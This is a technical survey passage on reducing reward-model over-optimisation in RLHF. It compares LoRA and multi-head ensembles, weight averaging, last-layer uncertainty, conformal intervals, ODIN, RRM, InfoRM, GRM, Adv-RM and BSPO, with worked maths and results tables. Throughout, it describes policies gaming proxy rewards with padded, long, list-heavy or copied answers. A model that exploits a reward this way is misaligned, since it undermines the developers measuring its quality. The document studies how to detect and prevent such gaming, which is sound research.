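Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that ensembles limit the size of each reward model, although larger reward models usually work better. Alternatives that need less memory either share most of the weights between members or keep only one model. Sharing weights may make the members' errors more alike, which would reduce the ensemble's protection against over-optimisation.

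### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, $A$ has 32 rows and $B$ has 32 columns, so together they hold 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Ensemble members can share one copy of $W_0$ and differ only in their adapters. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a five-member ensemble on Llama-2-7B by training only 1.25% of the parameters. The adapters add less than 0.2 GB to the shared model's 14 GB. They don't reduce the number of scoring passes, because each adapter changes the calculation inside the network.

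Random starting values did not make the adapters differ enough. $B$ starts at zero, so every member begins with the same body, and training moves it only a little. Zhai and colleagues therefore stack the $A$ matrices of all the members into one tall matrix. If the members are identical, its rank is no higher than that of a single adapter, and the rank rises as they become independent. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so training instead rewards a high value of

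$$\frac{\lVert A \rVert_*}{\lVert A \rVert_F},$$

the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Take two adapters that each have a single row of length 1. If the rows are the same, the singular values are $\sqrt2$ and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are at right angles, both singular values are 1 and the ratio is 1.41. Dividing by the lower norm stops training from raising the value simply by making the weights larger.

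The diversity term pushes the adapters' weights apart, but this doesn't guarantee that their scores differ in a useful way. The comparison loss doesn't guarantee it either, because Zhai and colleagues apply it to the average of the members' scores, which stays the same if one member's score rises and another's falls by the same amount. The amount of disagreement therefore depends heavily on the starting weights and the diversity term, and a team would have to check that it tracks real errors.

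On comparisons of helpful replies, a single fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B reward model ranked 68.5% of test pairs correctly. An ensemble of five adapters ranked 71.0% correctly without the diversity term and 72.0% with it. On Reddit summaries, with a much smaller model, all three methods were within 0.3 points of each other. As the policy drifted, disagreement among the adapters trained without the diversity term rose quickly and then stopped separating good summaries from over-optimised ones, whereas with the term it rose gradually throughout.

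Zhai and colleagues then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter summarisation policy, apparently with PPO, and scored it with a 6-billion-parameter gold model that had also labelled the training data. The policy still clearly over-optimised when trained on the mean reward from the diverse adapters. Subtracting the standard deviation from that mean removed the fall in gold reward across four seeds. However, computing the singular values adds time to training, and the penalty can discourage good but unusual responses.

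### Several scoring heads on one network

Members can also share the whole body and differ only in their scoring heads. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) gives the size of such an ensemble as $M + kL$, where $M$ is the number of parameters in the body, $L$ is the number in one head and $k$ is the number of heads. If a body with 7 billion parameters outputs 4,096 values, five heads add only about 20,000 parameters. One pass through the body is enough for all five scores.

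Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested this under PPO in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy on general instructions against a single reward model, three separate reward models, or one reward model with three heads. The reward models were the same size as the policy, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. Both ensembles used the lowest of their three scores. Over 15 epochs and three seeds, the single model's gold reward rose and then fell. The three-headed model avoided much of that fall and ended with about the same gold reward as the three separate models. It also needed only one epoch of reward-model training, versus three for the separate models.

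This is the most direct evidence that a shared-body ensemble can replace a full one in PPO, but the full ensemble was a weak baseline. Ahmed and colleagues stopped at three members because they understood Coste and colleagues to have found no gain from more, although four or five had in fact done better. The difference in training epochs also makes it harder to isolate the effect of sharing the body.

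The heads may well agree too much because, once the body's outputs are fixed, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in each head's weights, so heads trained on the same comparisons move towards the same solution. Their weights stay different mainly in directions about which the comparisons carry little information. Dwaracherla and colleagues preserved those differences by holding each head near its own random starting weights, whereas Ahmed and colleagues relied on random starts and the training procedure.

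### Averaging the weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models and average their weights into a single reward model. Fine-tuning still takes as much compute as it does for an ensemble, but PPO would need only one reward network and one pass through it.

To see why this can work, write $\bar\phi$ for the average weights and $\delta_i$ for member $i$'s departure from them. If the departures are small,

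$$r(\bar\phi + \delta_i) \approx r(\bar\phi) + \nabla r(\bar\phi) \cdot \delta_i.$$

The departures add up to zero, so the last term vanishes when we average over the members. The merged model's score is then approximately the ensemble's mean score.

Averaging usually fails for networks trained separately from scratch, because the same feature can end up in different units, so the average mixes unrelated quantities. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model avoid this, because fine-tuning changes the weights too little to alter which unit does what. Ramé and colleagues checked this by interpolating linearly between the weights of two fine-tuned reward models. Accuracy along the line was at least as high as the weighted average of the two models' accuracies, a property called linear mode connectivity. They also started every reward model from the same scoring head, first trained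 on the frozen supervised model, rather than from a random one.

The members still have to differ for averaging to help. Ramé and colleagues varied the data order, learning rate and dropout, and started some members from different checkpoints of the same supervised run. They could not use a separate pretraining run for each member, which was the most effective source of diversity in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

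#### What happens to memorised noise

Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels and compared a weight average of two reward models with the mean of the two models' scores. The weight average reproduced far fewer of the flipped labels. It was slightly less accurate on the correct training labels but more accurate on summaries from unfamiliar policies.

Their explanation uses a simplified two-stage network, in which the body extracts features and the head uses them to compute the score. Suppose each training run learns a given feature with probability $p$, and either learns it in both stages or not at all. Averaging the scores of many runs multiplies the feature's influence by $p$. Averaging the network weights multiplies it by $p$ in the body and again in the head, for a total of $p^2$. A quirk that one run in ten learned from a flipped label therefore keeps a tenth of its influence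 in an ensemble but only a hundredth in a weight average. A feature that every run learns has $p = 1$ and keeps all its influence in both. Ramé and colleagues therefore expect a preference for long summaries to survive if every member has it.

#### Results in reinforcement learning

Ramé and colleagues trained summarisation policies with a modified version of REINFORCE that uses a value function and a KL penalty, not with PPO. A policy trained for 3,500 steps on an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained for 3,000 steps on the best single model. With the averaged model, the quality score from a larger reward model still collapsed eventually, but later and from a higher peak. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further without raising the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

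The 79.4% comes from the same language model that labelled the training comparisons, so any preference of that labeller counts as quality. Ramé and colleagues also ran the ordinary ensemble with only two members, to save compute. The weight average of two models did better than that ensemble, but we can't infer from this how an average of six would compare with an ensemble of six.

A weight average gives no measure of disagreement, so it can't be used with any of the conservative aggregation rules. Two models with weights $\phi + \delta$ and $\phi - \delta$ average to $\phi$ for any $\delta$, so the merged network is the same whether or not its members agreed about a response. A team could keep the members on disk and occasionally score a batch of responses with all of them, which would show whether disagreement is growing during training without running every member at every step.

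### Uncertainty from the last layer

A single reward model can also supply its own estimate of uncertainty. Write $e$ for the embedding, the list of numbers that the body passes to the head, and $w$ for the head's weights, so that the score is $w \cdot e$. Zhang and colleagues collect the embeddings of all the training responses in one matrix and use it to judge how unfamiliar a new response is:

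$$M = \lambda I + \sum_{j} e_j e_j^\top, \qquad U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible, and $b$ scales the uncertainty. Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, and the training data contain 100 responses at $(1, 0)$ and one at $(0, 1)$. With $\lambda = b = 1$, $M$ has 101 and 2 on its diagonal. A new response at $(1, 0)$ then has an uncertainty of 0.10, while one at $(0, 1)$ has 0.71 because the training data contain so little in that direction.

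The method needs very little extra memory or computation. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, storing $M^{-1}$ at 32 bits takes 67 MB, and each response needs one multiplication by $M^{-1}$ after the usual scoring pass.

One weakness is that $M$ is built from individual responses, although people judged pairs. Suppose formal and casual answers are both common in the data, but every pair matches formal with formal or casual with casual. The comparisons then don't show how much people value formality, yet $U$ is small for both styles because both are common. If PPO moves from casual to formal answers, it relies on a score difference that was never checked against human comparisons.

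#### One pessimistic head for the whole batch

The simplest use of $U$ is to subtract a penalty from each response's reward. Zhang and colleagues' main method, AdvPO, instead looks for a single pessimistic head. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of some acceptable reference answers. Among all heads $w$ within a distance $b$ of the fitted head $\hat w$, measured by $M$, the least favourable one gives the policy an advantage of

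$$\min_{w}\, g \cdot w \;=\; g \cdot \hat w \;-\; b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}.$$

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how far $g \cdot w$ can fall below $g \cdot \hat w$. AdvPO is less pessimistic than a per-response penalty, which in effect uses a different worst-case head for every response, even though no single head could be that wrong about all of them. AdvPO also applies no penalty when the policy's average embedding matches that of the reference answers.

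#### How it did under PPO

In a gold-reward experiment with 7-billion-parameter proxies and no KL penalty, $U$ rose with the gap between proxy and gold scores. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less closely, particularly on summaries, and using five models instead of three did not help. Plain PPO over-optimised, while AdvPO kept the gold reward high.

Zhang and colleagues then trained on human preferences with a KL weight of 0.05. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table shows the percentages of prompts on which the first method won and lost; the rest were mostly ties.

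| Comparison | Assistant dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty against plain PPO | 33.5–27.0 | 50–30 |
| Per-response penalty against three 3-billion-parameter models | 39.5–31.0 | 64–26 |
| AdvPO against PPO with the same reference answers | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO against five low-rank adapters | 65.5–19.0 | 84–16 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

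The last row suggests that much of AdvPO's success on summaries came from the reference answers rather than the uncertainty estimate. AdvPO's lead over PPO with the same reference answers is a little under two standard errors on both tasks, because there were only 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts. The choice of checkpoint may also have helped AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest reward-model score, a rule that favours over-optimised policies. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising.

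The adapters' poor results count against Zhai and colleagues' method, but AdvPO had reference answers and the adapter ensemble did not. The full-size ensemble in these policy comparisons had three 3-billion-parameter models. It is still unknown whether a last-layer estimate can match several 7-billion-parameter models in PPO.

### Predicting a distribution instead of a score

A Bayesian last layer puts a probability distribution over the head's weights, so it gives each response a mean and a variance. Hahami and colleagues note that this takes one pass and a matrix multiplication of the same size as the one above. Other reward models learn the distribution of scores directly. In Dorka's 2024 version, as Hahami and colleagues describe it, the reward model predicts several quantiles and the policy trains on the lower ones.

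A predicted distribution can be wide because of aleatoric uncertainty, for example when people disagree about a response. PPO is more dangerous on responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the network has to extrapolate the width of its distribution just as it extrapolates the score.

#### Conformal intervals in GRPO

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the width reliable by checking it against held-out data. Its reward model learns from numerical ratings rather than comparisons and predicts a series of quantiles. For the 90% quantile, for example, training penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the prediction towards the value that 90% of ratings fall below. The predicted median serves as the reward.

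The quantiles divide the scale into bands. For each response in a calibration set, the method tries the narrowest band, then the narrowest run of two neighbouring bands, and so on, until the run covers the true rating. It then finds the number of bands that is enough for 90% of the calibration responses and uses the narrowest run of that many bands for every new response. This is a form of conformal prediction, and it guarantees 90% coverage on average if new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

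Pan and colleagues designed the intervals for use in GRPO. They convert each interval's width into a noise variance $\sigma_i^2$, subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards to get a signal variance $\sigma_s^2$, and replace the usual advantage with

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_i^2} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_s}.$$

In the paper's example, four responses have an average reward of 9. A padded, repetitive answer scores 20 and a good one scores 8, so ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of 1.66 and −0.15. If the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the other three, subtracting the average noise variance from the group's variance of about 44 leaves a signal variance of 18.25. The padded answer's advantage then drops to 0.40, as intended. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because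 the padded answer still counts fully towards the mean $\mu$. The method limits how strongly the policy copies the suspect response, but that response still lowers the advantages of the others.

It can also halt learning, because $\sigma_s^2$ and all the advantages fall almost to zero when the average noise variance exceeds the variance of the group's rewards. The published conversion makes this more likely. It divides the full width of the interval, rather than half of it, by the normal quantile, which overstates each noise variance fourfold.

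Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking and better alignment in their abstract, but their experiments test only how well the reward model predicts ratings. On the least uncertain half of the test responses, it explained 54.3% of the variance in HelpSteer ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best competing method, and it also led on two other datasets. They leave tests with a policy to future work and acknowledge that the calibration may fail when the policy drifts away from the calibration data, which is when the warning would matter most.

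### Errors that come from the shared backbone

Suppose the backbone gives almost the same embedding to a correct explanation and to one with a subtle mistake. Every head must then give the two almost the same score, because the embedding is a head's only input. The last-layer estimate $U$ is also almost the same for both, and it is small if correct explanations were common in the training data. Zhang and colleagues' theory contains a term for errors outside the last layer, but they bound it by a constant and drop it, even though the error itself can vary from one response to another.

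Adapters have a better chance, because they can change the embedding. One member might learn to detect the mistake while another does not, and their scores would then differ. But all the members start from the same frozen weights and learn from the same comparisons, so they may well all fail to detect it. A weight average would show no disagreement in either case.

Conformal intervals can reveal one version of the problem. If the calibration data contain both kinds of explanation with accurate ratings, the same embedding will appear with both high and low ratings, and the interval should be wide. The reward model still can't distinguish the two kinds. The intervals also don't reveal errors that appear only once PPO exploits them, or that the raters also missed.

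The results are more encouraging when a policy pushes a familiar feature too far. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted uncertainty estimates that measure distance from the training data, and $U$ does this even if every possible ensemble member would agree. But the penalty may still be too small. If longer answers move the embedding in one direction, the reward and $U$ both grow in proportion to the movement. In a direction with 10,000 training responses, each of length 1, and with $b = 3$, the penalty grows by only 0.03 per unit, so a reward that rises by 1 per unit will outweigh it however far the policy goes.

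Most of these experiments could easily miss a shared error. Ahmed and colleagues took the proxy and the gold model from the same OPT family, and Ramé and colleagues used PaLM models for the reward, the labels and the evaluation. An error common to the whole family would therefore also affect the gold score. Zhai and colleagues used gold models from other families, but the one for assistant replies had 3 billion parameters, fewer than the reward model it was used to evaluate. A team with 28 GB available might do better with two reward models from different families than with many heads or adapters on one, though nobody has compared these options under PPO.

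### Costs and evidence compared

The memory figures are for 7-billion-parameter reward models at 16 bits per parameter, with five members for methods that use more than one. They exclude the policy and PPO's other networks.

| Method | Memory | Scoring passes per response | Uncertainty estimate | Evidence under PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate models | 70 GB | 5 | Disagreement between models | Less over-optimisation in Coste and colleagues' and Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments |
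| Five low-rank adapters | 14.2 GB | 5 | Disagreement between adapters | Zhai and colleagues removed the fall in gold reward with an uncertainty penalty, apparently under PPO; lost clearly to AdvPO |
| Five heads on one body | 14 GB | 1 | Disagreement between heads | Ahmed and colleagues matched three separate models, using three heads at 1.3 billion parameters |
| Weight average of five models | 14 GB | 1 | None | None from Ramé and colleagues, who used REINFORCE |
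| Last-layer estimate | 14.1 GB | 1 | Distance from the training embeddings | Zhang and colleagues beat plain PPO, partly through reference answers |
| Bayesian last layer | About 14.1 GB | 1 | Variance of the predicted score | None from Hahami and colleagues, whose work is theoretical |
| Quantiles with conformal intervals | About 14 GB | 1 | Width of the interval | None; Pan and colleagues designed it for GRPO and trained no policy |

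## Training against known biases and unfamiliar responses

No way of combining reward models removes an error that they all make, such as the preference for lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Other methods change what a single reward model learns, which usually adds little overhead during PPO. Some remove the reward for features like length, some keep the model from fitting its training pairs too closely, and some deal with responses unlike any in the training data.

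### Separating length from quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two scoring heads, one for quality and one for length, and discarded the length head before reinforcement learning. During training, the comparison loss applies to the sum of the two scores, $r_Q + r_L$, and extra terms divide the work between the heads:

$$L = L_{\text{comparison}} + |\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell) + |w_Q \cdot w_L|.$$

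Here $\rho$ is the correlation between a head's scores and the response lengths $\ell$ across a training batch, and $w_Q$ and $w_L$ are the heads' weights. The second term pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero, the third pushes the length head's towards one, and the last keeps the two heads' weights orthogonal. Normalising the weights prevents training from minimising these terms by shrinking the quality head's weights to zero.

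With Vicuna-7B and 22,065 comparisons, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the quality head still seems to score long answers higher. People had chosen the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The ordinary reward model was right on 86.8% of those pairs and 39.3% of the rest, while the quality head was right on 82.4% and 45.4%. The quality head therefore scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model.

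The correlation term may explain this, because it mostly compares answers to different prompts. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so the head can reach zero correlation by lowering all scores on prompts that tend to get long answers. It can still give the longer of two answers to the same prompt a higher score.

The policies still improved. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers too, so Chen and colleagues compared policies at the same average length. At every length above about 210 tokens, the best PPO policies trained with the quality head beat the best ones trained with an ordinary reward model, even though Chen and colleagues had also tried reward clipping, a length penalty and more settings with the ordinary model. ReMax, a variant of REINFORCE, gave the same result. In a small study with eight students and 60 prompts per comparison, the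 raters preferred the ODIN policies at all three lengths tested. A stronger KL penalty also kept answers short, but it held the policy near its starting point and lowered its win score.

The main weakness is that a developer has to know the bias in advance and be able to measure it, and vagueness and flattery are harder to measure than length. The method also can't distinguish a padded answer from one that is long because it contains more information.

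### Balancing features without naming them

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, add training pairs that make such features useless for predicting the winner. They combine each prompt's preferred and rejected responses with the four responses to two other prompts. A response written for the prompt is labelled the winner over any borrowed one, even if the borrowed one won its original comparison. Two borrowed responses are labelled a tie. Each original comparison therefore yields eight new pairs with a winner and six ties.

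Borrowed responses are on average as long and as neatly formatted as the prompt's own, so neither length nor formatting predicts the winner of a new pair. A tie with score difference $d$ has the loss $-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-d)$, which is smallest at $d = 0$, so scoring one response higher for its length or formatting alone increases the loss. Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, so Liu, Xiong and colleagues ran the ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those on which its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2.

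With Gemma-2-9B and about 700,000 original comparisons, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came mainly from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The team tested policies with best-of-n and DPO but not with PPO. The next table shows the DPO results, including a comparison with ODIN. The win rates are against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length.

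| Reward model used to label the DPO pairs | Win rate | MT-Bench score | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 8.39 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 8.31 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 8.44 | 1,722 |

ODIN corrects only for length, yet it achieved more than three quarters of RRM's gain in win rate and scored slightly higher on MT-Bench. Length was probably most of the problem in this dataset. The ties made almost no difference.

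An earlier, similar attempt was less successful. Chen and colleagues report that Singhal and colleagues (2023) tried several changes to the training data, including using randomly chosen preferred responses as rejected ones, but the changes either lowered accuracy or left a clear correlation with length.

In principle, a reward model could still learn to prefer the longer response whenever both fit the prompt, because the augmented training set keeps the original comparisons. The much shorter policy outputs suggest that this didn't happen much. RRM would also need some adaptation for PPO, because it takes two responses at once and predicts the better one, whereas PPO needs a score for each.

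*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) replaces the borrowed responses with new training examples that a language model writes according to a causal graph of answer attributes. This allows more precise contrasts than random borrowing, but the developers must first describe the relevant attributes and define the graph.

### An information bottleneck

A reward model can also pick up quirks of its training pairs that have no name at all. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, limit how much the scoring head can know about a response. The body outputs a mean $m$ and a spread $v$ for each of a small set of numbers. Training draws each number at random as $s = m + v\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, and a small network $g$ turns the numbers into a score. The loss is

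$$L = -\log\sigma\big(g(s_w) - g(s_l)\big) + \kappa\,(K_w + K_l), \qquad K = \sum \tfrac12\big(m^2 + v^2 - 1 - \log v^2\big),$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence between the response's distribution and a standard normal one, and $\kappa$ sets the price of information. A number with $m = 0$ and $v = 1$ is pure noise and costs nothing. One with $m = 2$ and $v = 0.5$ reveals something about the response and costs 2.3 nats. The reward model therefore learns to keep a feature only if it improves the prediction of people's choices by more than it costs.

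The bottleneck should remove quirks that don't help to predict the labels. It gives much less protection against a bias that the labels contain. If people tend to choose longer answers, length helps to predict their choices, so the bottleneck is likely to keep it.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues used PPO in a gold-reward experiment similar to Coste and colleagues'. The gold score eventually fell with an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter reward model but kept rising with InfoRM at the same size, whether the labels were clean or a quarter of them were wrong. With the noisy labels, a KL penalty helped the ordinary reward model up to a weight of 0.001, but InfoRM still finished higher.

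They then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses, showing each pair in both orders. On requests for help, the InfoRM policy won 43.1% of comparisons and lost 23.8% against an ensemble that used the variance rule. Against a weight average, it won 41.1% and lost 25.5%. An ensemble of InfoRM models beat the ordinary ensemble by 48.7% to 15.6%, so the two methods can work together.

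The follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), repeated the comparison on four base models, again with PPO. The table shows the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM's policies, trained without a KL penalty, won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Base model | Against ordinary reward model with KL penalty, requests for help | The same, harmful prompts | Against ensemble mean, requests for help | Against ensemble minimum, requests for help |
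|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4–9.9 | 34.9–28.4 | 49.2–15.3 | 44.0–17.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5–9.1 | 37.6–32.9 | 40.3–20.2 | 55.5–16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1–14.7 | 29.7–37.8 | 34.8–22.0 | 46.2–17.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1–12.1 | 25.1–27.3 | 37.3–21.3 | 36.1–21.6 |

InfoRM won easily on requests for help. On harmful prompts, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did about as well as InfoRM, coming out ahead on Qwen and narrowly ahead on Llama3. The bottleneck therefore doesn't make the KL penalty unnecessary.

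#### Outliers as a warning

The compressed representation can also show when a policy is over-optimising the reward model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues group the policy's responses into clusters in this space and measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the supervised model. Their index is the sum of these distances, weighted by cluster size. With an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 of PPO and stayed high. With InfoRM, it remained much lower.

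The follow-up uses a more standard measure, the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the supervised model's responses in the compressed space. If those responses are roughly normally distributed, one can calculate how unusual a given distance is. The indicator is the share of responses too distant to be expected more than 1% of the time, so it should be about 1% at the start of training. Miao, Ding and colleagues also subtract a multiple of $D$ from the reward during PPO. On Qwen's harmful prompts, this turned the 29.7–37.8 defeat into a 33.9–27.1 win.

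The distance resembles Zhang and colleagues' last-layer estimate, except that it is measured from the supervised model's responses instead of the reward model's training data. A new and better kind of answer would therefore look like an outlier too. The evidence that outliers are bad responses comes from GPT-4, which was told to look for excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. Fluent answers with a factual error might not be outliers.

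### Keeping the ability to generate text

A new scoring head starts with random weights, so its first updates can damage useful features in the body. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to prevent this by keeping the original language-model head and training both heads together:

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{comparison}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}.$$

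The best version of $L_{\text{text}}$ rewards the language head for giving the preferred response a high probability. Askell and colleagues added a similar term during preference-model pretraining, but this one needs no data beyond the comparisons. The table shows the accuracy of 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward models on pairs like the training data and on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that differs from the training data.

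| Reward model | Familiar pairs, 40,000 comparisons | HHH, 40,000 | Familiar pairs, 400,000 comparisons | HHH, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 72.8% | 76.8% |
| With text loss (GRM) | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.2% | 79.8% |

GRM, a single model, trained on 40,000 comparisons, came within a point of the ordinary model trained on 400,000 and scored well above it on the unfamiliar test. With 400,000 training comparisons, the ensemble scored slightly higher than GRM on a second unfamiliar test, 73.7% to 73.4%.

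Yang, Ding and colleagues also report less over-optimisation under both best-of-n and PPO, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Later results suggest that the text loss isn't enough by itself. In Dai and colleagues' tests of their own method for PPO, plain PPO still over-optimised the main proxy reward models, even though all of them had been trained with a text loss of this kind. The loss may also preserve the biases that Christian and colleagues traced to base models.

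### Training on responses that fool the reward model

Another approach is to find the reward model's mistakes before running PPO. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) introduces Adv-RM, which searches for poor responses that a reward model scores highly and adds them to the model's training data. Suppose an ordinary response scores 2.0 and a poor one scores 5.0. If the ordinary response is labelled as better, the pair has a comparison loss of 3.05, compared with 0.69 for a pair with equal scores, so a few such examples can correct the scores substantially.

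Adv-RM's search found surprising failures in leading reward models, and training on them made RLHF more stable and produced better policies. Researchers don't have to specify a bias in advance, because the search isn't limited to particular weaknesses. However, Adv-RM relies on an ensemble to recognise when a high-scoring response is poor, so it can miss responses that every member overrates. It also takes about three times as much computation as standard RLHF.

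### Lowering the value of unfamiliar tokens

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, leave the reward alone and change PPO's value function. Their method, BSPO, uses the text loss for a second purpose. The language head learns which tokens are likely in the reward model's training responses, and a token counts as supported if the head gives it a probability $p$ above 0.0001. For a text $s_t$ that ends in token $a$, the value network trains towards

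$$V_{\text{target}}(s_t) = \begin{cases} \text{the usual PPO target} & \text{if } p(a \mid s_{t-1}) > 10^{-4}, \\ -15 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The figure of −15 is lower than the value of any real response. If the estimated value was 2 before an unsupported token, it should drop to about −15 after it, and PPO will then make that token less likely. (PPO usually takes later estimates into account as well. An ordinary next token brings the value back up, so the effective penalty is smaller than 17.)

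An ensemble penalty lowers the reward for whole responses, including familiar ones on which the members disagree. BSPO is meant to avoid penalising those familiar responses. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, training keeps improving the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

To test whether unsupported tokens indicate unreliable scores, they collected responses from three PPO runs and paired each with one from the initial policy. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of pairs when the PPO response had only supported tokens, and on 58–62% when it had at least one unsupported token. But unsupported tokens became more common as training went on, so part of this gap may arise because PPO had learned to exploit the proxy more, rather than from the tokens themselves.

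#### How it compared with ensembles

The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter gold model, a 7-billion-parameter policy and proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The ensembles had four members and used either the minimum or the variance rule. With BSPO, the gold reward kept rising at every proxy size and ended highest, while most of the alternatives, including the ensembles, over-optimised. BSPO also worked at KL distances where a KL penalty alone had failed, and when 15% of the labels were wrong.

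Dai and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o as the judge. After 158 steps of PPO, the BSPO policy won 57% of comparisons against the policy trained on the ensemble minimum and 63% against plain PPO. Between steps 79 and 158, BSPO's Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses, rose by 29 points, while the ensemble policy's fell by 6 and plain PPO's fell by 18.

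The ensembles may have been at a disadvantage. Coste and colleagues' conservative rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation completely. Dai and colleagues include a KL penalty in their pseudo-code for BSPO but describe none for their ensembles. A fairer test would tune the penalty separately for each method.

BSPO also depends on the threshold that separates supported from unsupported tokens. Thresholds from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ worked well, but improvement was slower at $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-7}$. An unusual name can fall below the threshold even when it is the correct answer, and a false or padded response can stay above it by using only common words. Because BSPO works through the value network, it can't be used directly with GRPO or RLOO.

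### Biases that need no name, and one that may

ODIN needs the developer to name the bias, and the causal-graph method needs a description of the relevant attributes. RRM, InfoRM, GRM, Adv-RM and BSPO need neither, but they rely on assumptions about what a bias looks like. Eisenstein and colleagues' policies learned to copy from the post being summarised, which is a difficult case for all these methods.

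RRM might even strengthen the reward model's preference for copied text. A summary borrowed from another post shares few words with the prompt, so the new pairs train the reward model to treat overlap with the prompt as a sign of quality. InfoRM may keep this feature because it helps a little to predict the labels, and GRM's text loss doesn't discourage it. Adv-RM won't detect the problem if every ensemble member rewards copying. BSPO would probably treat the copied words as supported, because they are easy for a language model to predict when the post is in its context. A team could measure the overlap and give it a separate head, as ODIN does for length, but it would first have to notice the copying by reading the policy's summaries.

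## Selecting the reward model to give to PPO

A team that tries several of these training methods ends up with several candidate reward models, and a full PPO run on each takes too much compute. Teams usually pick the candidate with the highest accuracy on a test set of ranked responses instead. Accuracy helps predict how good the resulting policy will be, but the most accurate candidate often doesn't produce the best policy, as happened with the two reward models that Wang, Zeng and colleagues tried under RLOO.

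### What pairwise accuracy measures

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people, or a gold model, preferred. It ignores the size of the gap, so scores of 0.51 and 0.50 count as much as scores of 5 and 0. It also depends on where the test responses came from. Benchmarks mostly use responses from other models, whereas in PPO the reward model scores only the current policy's responses.

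Accuracy also gives little weight to the highest-scoring responses, which PPO will make more common. Suppose a reward model orders ordinary responses perfectly but gives its highest scores to terrible responses, which the policy writes once per thousand samples. It would still rank about 99.8% of random pairs correctly, but best-of-1,000 would select a terrible response for 63% of prompts. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) warns that average rewards can hide the same problem, because the proxy and gold scores may differ mainly in the high-scoring tail.

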